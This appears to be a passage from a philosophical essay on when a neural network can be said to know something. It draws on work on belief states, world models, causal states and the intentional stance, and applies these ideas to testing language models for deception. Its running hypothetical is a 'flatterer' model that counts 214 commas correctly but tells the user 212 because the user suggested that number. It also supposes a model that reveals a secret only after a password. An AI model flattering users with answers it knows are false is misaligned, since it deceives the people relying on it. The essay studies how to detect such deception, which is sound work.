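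The word "every" matters, as an example from *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) shows. A process emits 0, then 1, then a random bit, and repeats. An observer starts at an unknown place in the cycle. After seeing "01", the observer knows that the random bit comes next. After "10", the next symbol is equally likely to be the fixed 0 or the fixed 1. In both cases the next symbol is 0 with probability one half, so a test that looks one symbol ahead puts the two histories in the same class. A test that looks two symbols ahead separates them, because the second symbol must be 0 after "01" but is 1 three quarters of the time after "10".

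Shalizi and Crutchfield proved that no grouping of histories predicts the future better than the causal states do, and that no equally good grouping is simpler. They measure simplicity by the entropy of the classes, the average number of bits needed to record which class a history is in. If a class contains histories from two different causal states, its forecast is a mixture of two different forecasts, which is more uncertain than those forecasts are on average. So in a grouping that predicts as well as possible, each class lies inside a single causal state, which makes the causal states the coarsest such grouping. They are also the only one with the lowest entropy, except that histories of probability zero can be classified in any way.

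The theorem assumes that the symbols are discrete, that the analyst knows all the probabilities exactly, and that the process is stationary (its statistics do not change over time). The exception for probability zero does not matter for prediction, but it can matter for K, because K does not depend on how probable the runs are. Myhill and Nerode's version uses no probabilities, so it needs no such exception.

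These results make the proposal attractive, because the analyst gets one grouping without choosing a cell boundary, distance, noise level or family of probes. Shalizi and Crutchfield say the aim is to "let the process describe itself, on its own terms". The proposal also decides between h and the output of the three-input network, both of which pass Moses's test for conscious actions. If the analyst must take the coarsest local state that passes, only the output remains, and the network doesn't know b.

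Two prompts are equivalent for a language model if the model gives the same next-token probabilities whenever the same text follows both. The probability of a whole reply is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so equivalent prompts also lead to the same distribution of replies.

### Belief states in small transformers

Shai and colleagues asked whether transformers organize their activations in this way. They generated training text from hidden Markov models, which move at random among hidden states and emit a token with each move. An observer who knows the model but sees only the tokens can assign a probability to each hidden state. Shai and colleagues call this list of probabilities, written η, the belief state. When the token x arrives, the observer updates it to

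η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ ÷ (the sum of the entries of ηT⁽ˣ⁾)

where row i and column j of the matrix T⁽ˣ⁾ hold the probability of emitting x and moving from state i to state j. The belief state fixes the probability of every future, so two histories with the same belief state are in the same causal state.

The Mess3 process has three hidden states and three tokens. Each belief state is a point in a triangle, and together the points form a fractal. Shai and colleagues trained a small transformer on sequences from Mess3 and fitted a linear map from its last layer's 64-dimensional activations to the belief states. The fractal appeared in the activations and grew sharper during training. When they fitted the map on 20% of the data, it worked about as well on the rest. To check whether the fitting alone could produce the fractal, they shuffled the belief states among the inputs and fitted the map again, and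 it sent every input to the centre of the triangle.

Another process emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 exactly when the first two differ. It has 36 belief states, many of which give the same probabilities for the next token. Training rewards a transformer only for predicting the next token, but the network still represented these belief states differently. Distances between its representations closely matched distances between the belief states (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect linear fit) and poorly matched distances between next-token probabilities (R² = 0.31). The linear map could recover the belief states from all layers together but not from the last layer alone. An analyst who wants a state that accounts for behaviour several tokens ahead should therefore look at more than the last layer.

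However, the process defines the 36 classes, and Shai and colleagues know them because they chose the process. The network's activations for histories in one class are close together but not identical, and its output probabilities only approximate the correct ones. If histories were grouped by the network's exact output probabilities, there could be far more than 36 classes. For ordinary text, nobody has a list of the hidden states to compare a large language model with.

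### Testing language models against a known automaton

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested models' behaviour directly in settings where the correct classes are known. In one setting, they trained transformers on directions for taxi routes in Manhattan, using a map of 4,580 intersections. Each sequence gives a start, a destination and a series of turns. The correct state is the current intersection together with the destination.

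Looking only at the next token would be a poor test here. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a version of Connect 4 in which players drop disks into seven columns until the board is full. If the columns are 1,000 disks high, a program that ignores the board and always gives each column a probability of 1/7 makes a legal next move in more than 99% of positions.

Their own tests look at longer continuations, and count a continuation as accepted if the model gives each of its tokens a probability above 0.01. The compression score is how often the model accepts the same continuations after two routes that lead to the same state. Distinction recall is measured on routes that lead to different states. It is the share of continuations legal after one route but not the other that the model separates correctly.

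| Routes in the training data | Legal next turn | Probe finds the intersection | Compression | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Shortest paths with random variation | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

A linear probe could thus read the taxi's position from the activations of models whose behaviour did not treat that position consistently. When Vafa and colleagues forced detours by replacing about one turn in ten with the legal turn that the model ranked lowest, only 6% of the shortest-path model's routes were valid, while nearly all of the random-walk model's routes still were.

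The two scores have different implications for K. If the view is the set of continuations that the model accepts, a poor compression score means that two routes to the same place give different views. The view then carries information about the route as well, which does not reduce the model's knowledge of its position. The random-walk model separated the sampled states perfectly, so on that sample it knew where the taxi was, even though half the time it failed to treat two routes to one place alike. Vafa and colleagues count this failure as a defect in the model's map, which it is for navigation, but under K every difference in behaviour counts towards knowledge, whether or not it is the right difference. For the same reason, the low recall of the other two models does not show that they were ignorant of their position, since their behaviour at two places may have differed in the wrong respects.

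Vafa and colleagues also gave language models seating puzzles. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues determined the answer, but its compression score was 0.21 and its distinction recall 0.56. These models are several generations old, so the scores are mainly of historical interest.

### Groupings that predict their own future

If two prompts are behaviourally equivalent, they remain equivalent after the same token is added to both, because that token and any text after it form a continuation of the original prompts. Cells generally lack this property. With equivalence classes, the current class and the next token determine the next class, so an analyst can follow the classes without looking at the activations.

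Some researchers make this property the criterion for a good grouping. Rosas, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *Software in the natural world*, compare it to the independence of software from hardware. When a computer runs the instruction c = a + b, the value of c depends on the values of a and b, not on what individual electrons do. They call a grouped process informationally closed if its own past predicts its future as well as the detailed past does:

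I(past of Z; future of Z) = I(past of X; future of Z)

Here X is the detailed process, Z is the grouped one and I is mutual information.

A related property, lumpability, applies to memoryless processes, in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state. A grouping is strongly lumpable if, for any two classes, every member of the first has the same probability of moving into the second. In the looping network, the original pairs are strongly lumpable because each pair leads to another pair, as 0 and 1 lead to 2 and 3. The shifted cells are not, because 5 and 6 share a cell but lead to 7 and 0, which are in different cells. A grouping is weakly lumpable if the grouped process is memoryless only for certain starting probabilities, so a verdict that relied on weak lumpability could change with the probabilities the analyst gave to the runs.

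Closure by itself doesn't single out one grouping. In the loop, the even and odd values of h also form two lumpable classes, since adding 2 never changes whether h is even or odd. With these classes, the network knows c but not a or b. The constant grouping is also closed. Rosas and colleagues prove that the closed groupings form a hierarchy, from the full detail to a single class, and they take the hierarchy as the description of the system, but deciding whether a network knows c requires one level of it.

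Once the outputs are fixed, behavioural equivalence gives the coarsest closed grouping in which all states in a class have the same output. In the loop, the classes are the original pairs if the output is whether h is at least 4, and the even and odd values if the output is c.

### Which outputs, and which continuations?

The observer therefore still has to choose which outputs count. For a language model, these could be the probabilities, the chosen tokens, or only the text that reaches the user, without the scratchpad. The grouping also depends on which continuations are allowed. Suppose the three-input network adds a later number d to h before comparing the result with 4. If d is always 0, there are two classes. If d can be any whole number from 0 to 3, there are five, because the values 0, 1, 2 and 3 of h each form their own class and the larger values share one. If d can be any whole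 number from −3 to 3, each of the eight values of h has its own class. On the input 010, the network knows only a in the first case, and a, b and c in the other two.

Shalizi and Moore, in *What Is a Macrostate?*, defend the approach against a similar objection from physics, where the question is whether quantities such as entropy describe a gas or our ignorance of it. They agree that what an observer can and wants to measure is subjective. But once the observer has chosen the measurements, the system's dynamics fix the unique coarsest refinement of them that predicts its own future. Observers who measure a fluid's overall pressure and observers who measure its density at each point get different states, and both sets of states support well-tested theories.

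The reply shows that the choice is limited, but it does not show that the choice is harmless. Two physicists who choose different states need not contradict each other, but two examiners who do so can disagree about whether a model lied. A defender could add that choosing the set of runs already includes choosing the possible continuations, and that a product's design determines which outputs reach a user. That is reasonable for a shop's AI assistant with a known interface, but less so for weights that anyone can download.

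### When every prompt behaves differently

If the analyst allows every continuation, almost every prompt may fall into its own class. In the earlier example, a user pastes a contract with 214 commas and the model answers 212. If the model can copy out the contract when asked, contracts that differ by one comma produce different copies and so fall into different classes. The model then counts as knowing that there are 214 commas, and its miscount is again a deception. Grouping prompts by exact probabilities would have the same effect even without a request to copy if, as seems likely, those probabilities identify the prompt.

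Defenders can allow some tolerance in the probabilities. Vafa and colleagues need one because language models give nearly every token some probability above zero. Their threshold of 0.01 still sorts prompts into equivalence classes, but it separates a token with probability 0.0101 from one with 0.0099. They checked how their results changed with other thresholds and acceptance rules. Treating probabilities as the same whenever they are close would bring back the failures of introspection, because closeness is not transitive. A defender might base the tolerance on what an observer could detect. Telling a probability of 0.5 from one of 0.5001 takes on the order of 100 million samples, which no user will collect, but someone would still have to decide how many samples to allow.

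No tolerance of this kind deals with the request to copy the contract, because the two copies differ visibly. The defender has to restrict the continuations instead. Suppose the only output that counts is the answer to the question about commas. The model's class then includes every contract for which it answers 212. Some of these do have 212 commas, so the model doesn't know that its answer is wrong, and the miscount is an honest mistake. Unfortunately, this grouping gives the same verdict on a flatterer, a model that can count correctly but says 212 because the user suggested that number. The flatterer would also say 212 about a contract that really had 212 commas, so by this grouping it doesn't know that its answer is false.

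Adding the follow-up question "What did you actually count?" separates the two cases, because the flatterer now answers 214 and the other model repeats 212. If the flatterer gives this answer only when there are 214 commas, it knew the correct number and its first answer was deceptive. So the verdict depends on which follow-up questions the analyst allows, and it is hard to give a rule that allows this one but excludes the request to copy the contract.

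### Information that never reaches an output

Under behavioural equivalence, anything that makes no difference to the outputs considered counts as unknown, like b in the three-input network. Taken strictly, the proposal rules out knowledge that would not show in a model's outputs under any continuation, which will worry people who look inside models for hidden knowledge.

Shalizi and Crutchfield's defence would be that causal states keep every difference in the past that affects the future, so the information they discard could never help the network or harm anyone. Causal states keep more hidden information than they may seem to. If a model reveals a secret only after a certain password, the password is one of the possible continuations, so the secret counts as known even before anyone enters it. Likewise, an unusual follow-up question might have drawn out the right answers that Gekhman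 and colleagues' probe ranked first but the models never gave.

The defence is weaker if someone may change the network. Further training, or adding a vector to its activations, could make its outputs depend on b. The defender can count such changes as continuations too, but almost everything in the activations then affects the outputs under some change, so the grouping approaches the exact view again.

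Ignorance is also much harder to establish than knowledge. One continuation can show that two prompts belong to different classes, but an examiner must rule out a difference under every continuation to show that they belong to the same class. Vafa and colleagues give two positions in their version of Connect 4 that a four-move sequence can distinguish, but about 8.8 × 10²⁷ sequences of 29 moves cannot. An examiner could try a million of these longer sequences, see no difference, and wrongly conclude that the positions were equivalent.

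## Is any choice of state, runs and grouping more than the observer's decision?

An examiner who groups prompts by the network's behaviour has still picked the outputs and continuations that count. A choice that was more than the observer's decision would have to meet four conditions:

- Facts about the network, its history or its surroundings fix the choice.
- The verdicts are not trivial, so the network knows some facts about its prompt but not all of them.
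- Small changes to the network or the run set leave most verdicts as they were.
- The choice serves the purpose for which someone ascribes knowledge, such as telling a lie from a mistake.

Several candidate ways of grouping runs fail. A constant view, which puts every run in one group, is stable but trivial. The exact view, which groups runs only when their states are identical, implies that a model knows every comma in a contract. Chaining groups runs that are linked by a series of similar states, so the analyst's decision to include two more runs can change the verdict on every input.

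To meet the condition about facts, the facts must determine the rule as well as the verdicts it gives. Once someone chooses the rule "round h down to an even number", the network's numbers determine every verdict, just as the weather determines what a Celsius thermometer shows. But the weather gives no reason to choose Celsius over Fahrenheit, and the network may give no reason to choose that rule over another.

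### Letting the purpose decide

Halpern and Moses choose the view to suit the application. McCarthy (1979), in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, takes a similar approach to belief and knowledge, but has separate tests for whether an ascription is legitimate and whether it is useful. It is legitimate if it expresses the same information about a machine as it would about a person, and useful if it helps someone understand, predict or repair the machine.

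His simplest case is a thermostat with three possible beliefs, that the room is too cold, too hot or OK. He thinks ascribing these beliefs is legitimate but hardly useful, because anyone can understand a thermostat without them. Ascribing them is more useful for thermostats as a class, which share these beliefs although they measure temperature in different ways.

A fault in his own heating shows how talking this way can be useful. The upstairs rooms were too hot, so he asked whether the upstairs thermostat wrongly believed that they were cold, or the furnace thermostat wrongly believed that the water was cold. Each hypothesis pointed to a different part to inspect. Neither thermostat turned out to have a false belief; a controller had "tried" to shut off the hot water, but a valve was stuck.

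McCarthy also asks whether a thermostat still knows that the room is too cold after someone has cut its wires to the furnace. He wants to say that it does, because this helps with the repair. Similarly, h in the three-input network carries b, but the output ignores it. If we group states by behaviour, the thermostat doesn't know that the room is too cold and the network doesn't know b, but someone repairing them has reason to say that they do.

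The set of runs also depends on the purpose and the level of detail. McCarthy says that information requires a space of possibilities, and that an ascription should distinguish the machine's present state from its other states or from the states of other machines. A technician comparing two models lets the weights vary, while a user asking how the model interpreted a question varies only the prompt. Fagin and colleagues remark that a system may look deterministic at one level of analysis and nondeterministic at the level of electrons, so two analysts may disagree about whether a prompt leads to one run or many.

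Some purposes leave no freedom in the choice of view. A proof that a task is impossible may rely on the machine not knowing some ground fact. If the proof uses a view coarser than the complete history, a critic can object that the machine might know the fact under a finer view. Only the complete history, or a view that groups the points in the same way, rules out this objection.

Similarly, if the operator wants to promise that the shop's assistant can no longer reveal the number from its deleted scratchpad, the right view is everything the system now stores and can use, because its later replies depend only on that, new input and chance. If the software has recomputed the cache, this view is the same in all ten runs, so the assistant can only guess the number.

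A test for deception has no single purpose of this kind. One examiner may want to hold a developer responsible for false statements, another to predict whether the model will make more of them, and a third to find the component at fault. Under the exact view, the test labels every model that miscounts commas as deceptive, which helps none of them. If the view includes only the answer, the test does not label the flatterer as deceptive, even though the flatterer could have counted correctly. This may satisfy the first examiner but not the second.

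Defenders of this position can answer that a choice can be relative to a purpose without being arbitrary. Whether a rope is strong enough depends on the load, but a climber can still be wrong about whether it will hold. Similarly, an examiner who has stated a purpose can be wrong about which view serves it, and about what the network knows on that view. This answer is sound, but the disagreement is then about purposes, and a developer and a regulator may well have different ones.

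### Descriptions that save space

The philosopher Daniel Dennett looked for a position between treating a system's beliefs as plain fact and treating them as merely the observer's decision. People ascribe beliefs and desires to a system because this lets them predict it, a strategy he called the intentional stance. In "Real Patterns" (1991), he argued that such an ascription can capture something real. On his account, data contain a pattern if some description of them is shorter than a complete list.

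Suppose a model answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions and gets 950 right. A list of its answers takes 1,000 bits. Someone who has the correct answers can reproduce the list from the statement "the model knows the answers" and a record of the 50 exceptions, which takes about 280 bits. Now suppose 60 of the questions are about football, and 30 of the 50 errors are on these questions. The description "the model knows the answers, except on football, where it guesses" needs 60 bits for the football answers and about 136 for the other 20 errors. This is about 85 bits shorter, minus the few bits needed to name the subject. By Dennett's standard, the shorter description is a reason, independent of taste, to call the model ignorant about football, even though it got half of the football questions right.

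The reason is weaker when the exception saves few bits. If only six questions are about football and the model gets three of them wrong, the exception saves about 7 bits. Specifying one subject from a list of 128 also takes 7 bits, so whether the exception gives a net saving depends on the list of subjects the analyst started with.

*Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* describes a related preference for economy, in which a smaller set of beliefs is better than a larger one if it accounts for everything the larger one does. McCarthy points out that stones then have no beliefs. Under K, by contrast, a stone knows that Paris is the capital of France whenever this is true in every run. Ascribing this knowledge doesn't help us predict anything about the stone, so by a standard of economy we should drop it.

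Dennett's patterns can have exceptions, so they support something closer to a probability threshold than to K. They also save less effort for someone with the weights and a fast computer, who can predict a model's replies without ascribing anything to it. McCarthy answers that such a simulation may be a billion times too slow, or may lack the facts it needs about the environment. He is right about people, but how much effort is worth saving then depends on who is predicting.

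Two descriptions of a model can also be equally good. A model that gives in to a user's wrong answer may know the right answer and prefer to please, or it may come to believe whatever the user says. If both descriptions are equally short and fit every reply equally well, Dennett accepts that there may be no further fact to decide between them. Collecting more replies will often favor one description, but it isn't guaranteed to.

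### Finding any pattern in anything

The possibility that anyone can find any pattern anywhere is a more serious problem than ties. In *Representation and Reality* (1988), the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary object implements every finite automaton, leaving inputs and outputs aside. For example, suppose an automaton alternates between states A and B each minute for seven minutes. Heat and gravity from outside keep changing a stone's exact physical state, so the stone has a different state in each of those minutes, s₁ to s₇. If we define A as "s₁, s₃, s₅ or s₇" and B as "s₂, s₄ or s₆", the stone goes through A, B, A, B, A, B, A, as the automaton does.

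David Chalmers replied in 1996 that this construction covers only what the stone happened to do. To implement an automaton, an object must also satisfy the automaton's rules for what would have happened in other states and with other inputs. He saw that simple devices can meet even this requirement when the automaton has no inputs, so he also required the automaton's state to have several parts. Each part must match a separate part of the object, and the parts must affect one another as the rules require.

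K already includes most of Chalmers's first demand, because a network knows a fact only if the fact holds in every possible run with the same view. A grouping built from a single run, as Putnam's was, therefore does not establish knowledge. But an analyst can still group states from different runs, as Putnam grouped states from different minutes. If the analyst puts the values 1, 3, 5 and 7 of the hidden value h into one class and 0, 2, 4 and 6 into another, the three-input network knows c at all eight inputs. This grouping covers every counterfactual run, although nothing in the network treats 1 and 5 alike.

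Chalmers's demand for separate parts is stronger. In the experiments on causal abstraction, maps that left the neurons unchanged or recoded them linearly identified the algorithm the network had learned in training, whereas flexible maps aligned any algorithm with the network. But networks often spread a feature over many neurons, and if we required strict separation, we would have to deny that a network knows things a simple probe can find in it. So somebody has to decide how much recoding to allow.

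Putnam's argument trivializes only a weaker claim than K, that there is some grouping on which the network knows p. This is true of every fact p that the prompt determines, provided that different prompts lead to different activations. K itself is not trivial, because on any fixed grouping a claim that the network knows p is definitely true or false, and could be either. An analyst can guard against the trivial result by choosing the grouping without looking at p. The odd and even classes would be acceptable if there were a reason for them that did not mention c, such as a later layer responding only to whether h is odd.

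### Reading a machine as a reasoner

Several formal studies have made the freedom in such readings exact. Virgo, Biehl and McGregor (2021), in *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners*, define when someone can consistently treat a machine's states as beliefs. The machine has a set of states, a set of inputs and a rule that gives its next state. An interpretation adds a model of some hidden variable that produces the inputs, and a map ψ, called an interpretation map, which assigns to each state a probability distribution over that variable. If the hidden variable does not change, the interpretation is consistent when, for every possible move from y to y′ on an input s that the belief at y does not rule out,

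ψ(h | y′) = ψ(h | y) φ(s | h) ÷ Σ ψ(k | y) φ(s | k)

where h is a value of the hidden variable (not the network's hidden value), φ(s | h) is the probability that the model gives to s when the variable has that value, and the sum runs over all values k. The machine's new state must thus stand for the belief that Bayes' rule gives.

One of their machines receives a stream of two symbols, say heads and tails, and stores only n, the number of heads minus the number of tails. An analyst can read it as working out which of two coins produces the stream. Suppose that coin 1 lands heads three times in four, coin 2 one time in four, and both are equally likely at the start. Each head multiplies the odds on coin 1 by 3 and each tail divides them by 3, so the odds are 3ⁿ to 1. When n is 2, the machine "believes" with probability 90% that it faces coin 1. If the coins instead land heads two times in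 three and one time in three, the odds are 2ⁿ to 1 and the probability is 80%. Both readings fit every move the machine can make. If knowing requires a probability of at least 90%, then when n is 2 the machine knows which coin it faces on the first reading but not the second.

Virgo and colleagues conclude that the machine's internal dynamics cannot determine which interpretation is correct. Their definition does not mention the machine's actual surroundings, so both interpretations remain consistent even if the symbols come from a traffic counter. In terms of K, each interpretation supplies its own set of runs. Every machine also has a trivial interpretation, in which the hidden variable has only one possible value, much as every network has a constant view.

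The conditions still exclude some interpretations. If a finite machine could move by chance from a given state and input to any state, all its states would have to represent the same updated belief, and the machine could learn nothing. A non-trivial interpretation therefore requires some moves between states to be impossible. This hardly restricts a network that computes without randomness, because almost every move is impossible for it.

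Later work adds goals. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) deals with tasks in which an agent sees only part of its situation. It checks whether a system's physical dynamics are consistent with a reading as a rational agent that has beliefs and a goal, whereas Dennett compares how well different stances predict. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, consider only a system's external behaviour. They pair the behaviour with an imagined environment and a success event, and count the reading as permissible if the behaviour maximises the probability of success.

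They prove that every system has at least one permissible reading, and that some reading makes a system's actual behaviour the only best one exactly when the system is deterministic. To construct such a reading, the theorist imagines an environment in which doing anything else makes success permanently impossible. Under this reading, a model that miscounts commas, and whose software always picks the most probable token, counts as believing that it must write "212" or fail.

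McGregor and colleagues doubt that such a reading would ever be fruitful, but they admit that their framework can't rank it below a sensible one. They suspect that limits on memory and computation may help, because these might prevent an agent from holding some of the beliefs. In the companion paper on the mathematics, *Formalising the intentional stance 2*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) question whether behaviour could even in principle separate agents from everything else.

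An experiment might separate them by changing the consequences of the system's actions. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent, roughly, as a system whose policy would change if its actions had different effects, and derives an algorithm that finds agents from data. The data must contain the right variables, however. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) objects that the algorithm finds an agent in one version of an example about a mouse and none in another, although the two are essentially the same causal model and differ only in whether the analyst included extra variables that set the probabilities of the ordinary ones. The later paper replaces the yes-or-no verdict with a continuous measure. Neither approach would be enough for K, since finding that a model is an agent does not show which facts it knows.

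### What training selected

In a footnote, Virgo and colleagues allow that a designer's intention, or evolution, might favour one interpretation where the dynamics do not. Philosophers have built theories of meaning on this idea. Fred Dretske, in *Explaining Behavior* (1988), held that a state acquires the function of indicating something when learning gives the state control over behaviour because it indicates that thing. Ruth Millikan looks at whatever uses the state and asks under which conditions past uses succeeded. Nicholas Shea, in *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018), looks for the relations between states and the world that explain how a system achieves the outcomes that evolution or learning has stabilised.

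Training is a kind of learning, so these accounts apply to networks. If training rewarded the three-input network for reporting a, then h has the function of carrying a, and its ability to carry b and c is a by-product. The natural grouping then separates values of h below 4 from values of 4 or more, and under that grouping the network knows a but not b.

The accounts also handle the contract case well. Suppose that training installed a component in the flatterer because counting helped, and that this component registers 214 before another part of the network substitutes the user's number. The component's function is to indicate the count, so there is a reason to use its state as the view, and the examiner can call the answer deceptive. The honest miscounter has a component with the same function, but it registers 212. The model's activations still determine the correct number, but no component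 with the function of indicating the count registers it. Behavioural equivalence could separate these two models only with a well-chosen follow-up question.

A state can have a function without being knowledge, because it can fail to perform that function. The miscounter's component has the function of indicating the number of commas even when it indicates the wrong one. An analyst who wants K has to take the view from the function and still needs a run set, which could also come from training. If the run set is the list of training examples, every coincidence in them counts as knowledge, as it did with the taxi firm's log, and a new prompt is not a possible point. If the run set is every text that the same process could have produced, someone has to describe the process and decide whether it includes typing errors, planted documents and hostile users.

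Training may also leave the level of detail open. The standard example in philosophy is a frog that snaps at small dark moving things. If all such things around it are flies, success in finding flies, food or small dark things explains equally well why the frog's detector survived. Suppose likewise that the three-input network was trained only on 000, 010, 101 and 111, where c always equals a, and that its output always matched both. When it outputs 1 on the new input 100, it has either reported a correctly or misreported c. The weights show that a causes the output, which favours saying that it reports a, but the developers may have wanted it to report c.

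What training selected a component to do is a fact about the network, and using it to judge what the network knows attributes some knowledge to the network but not every kind. Critics object that, on this view, two networks with identical weights would differ in what they know if training produced one and a random number generator produced the other. Defenders can reply that nobody will ever encounter such a pair. A more practical difficulty is that a model learns first to predict text and then to please its raters, and a component may serve both purposes. An examiner would also have to show that a component is there because it performs counting, and a record of falling errors during training does not show that.

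### When every admissible choice gives the same verdict

If facts and purposes rule out some choices but leave more than one, an examiner can ascribe knowledge only when all the remaining choices agree. McCarthy proposed a rule of this kind for belief, under which a machine believes p in a given state if every "reasonably good" way of assigning beliefs to it includes p in that state.

Halpern and Moses prove a theorem about the two generals that holds for every interpretation of "knows" in which a processor's knowledge depends only on its history and it knows only truths. This includes interpretations that use no view function. Where messages can always fail to arrive, a group has common knowledge of a fact after some messages have arrived if and only if it would have had that knowledge had none arrived. The generals therefore cannot coordinate an attack, whichever of these interpretations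 is right.

The same two conditions cannot establish that a machine knows something, because an interpretation on which no processor ever knows anything satisfies both. No claim that a machine knows something therefore holds under every choice the conditions allow, and establishing such a claim requires allowing fewer choices.

Once the admissible views and run sets are listed, the two laws for ground facts reduce the number of cases to check. If the network knows a fact on the coarsest view and in the largest run set, it knows it on every listed view and in every listed run set. If it does not know the fact on the finest view and in the smallest run set, it does not know it on any of them. Suppose the admissible views of the three-input network are the input, h and the output, and all eight inputs are possible. On 101, the network knows a on all three views, but b and c are undecided because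 the output does not determine them. Adding the constant view makes a undecided too.

Where the list has no coarsest view, the analyst should say how the rule treats repeated Ks, as in "knows that it knows". Under both the original pairs and the shifted pairs, the network knows at 010 that a is 0. Under each grouping taken separately, it also knows that it knows this, so positive introspection holds if the analyst evaluates a whole statement under one grouping at a time. If "knows" means "knows under both groupings", positive introspection fails, because the original pairs do not distinguish 010 from 011, where the network knows that a is 0 under the original pairs but not under the shifted pairs.

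McCarthy expected disagreement to be rare, and compared ascribing beliefs with solving a cryptogram. Nobody can prove that a solution is unique, but people almost never find two different ones unless the text is very short. Claude Shannon's theory of secrecy (1949) explains why. A cipher that replaces each letter by another has 26! possible keys, so identifying the right one takes about 88 bits of information. The regularities of English supply roughly 3 bits per letter, so after about 30 letters only one key is likely to fit. If the cipher uses a fresh random key for every letter, the key grows with the text, and every message of the right length fits. Maps from activations to beliefs can resemble either cipher. If the map must be linear with few parameters and is tested on many prompts, few rival maps will fit, but if arbitrary maps are allowed, all the rivals fit.

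*Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* also lists what makes an ascription good. Beliefs should include the obvious consequences of other beliefs, change in reasonable ways, be as consistent as possible, and help to explain the machine's behaviour as a pursuit of its goals. McCarthy thinks these criteria should stay vague. He also wants a machine's assertions to be among its beliefs unless one of its ascribed goals involves lying, which is a poor guide for a test of deception because it makes the examiner presume honesty. The examiner will conclude that a flattering machine is lying only after deciding on other grounds that it has a goal that requires false statements.

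Facts about the system exclude some choices whatever the observer's purpose. Halpern and Moses require knowledge to depend on history, which excludes the server's log of arrival times because the log never reaches the model. Weights that the operator never changes also limit which runs are possible for that model. Other exclusions depend on why someone is asking. The complete history still contains the number that the assistant wrote before the software deleted it, so if the complete history is admissible, it is undecided whether the assistant knows the number. An operator who cares only about what the assistant can still reveal will exclude the complete history, and then the assistant does not know the number on any remaining view.

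Every model knows that there are 214 commas if its state is its exact activations, but neither the miscounter nor the flatterer knows this if its state is only its answer. The contract is therefore undecided when its list of choices ranges from the exact activations to the answer alone. A court might treat an undecided case as one in which nobody has proved deception. A safety tester who fears missing a deceptive model might treat it as a reason to investigate further, and could use the components that training selected for counting to shorten the list.
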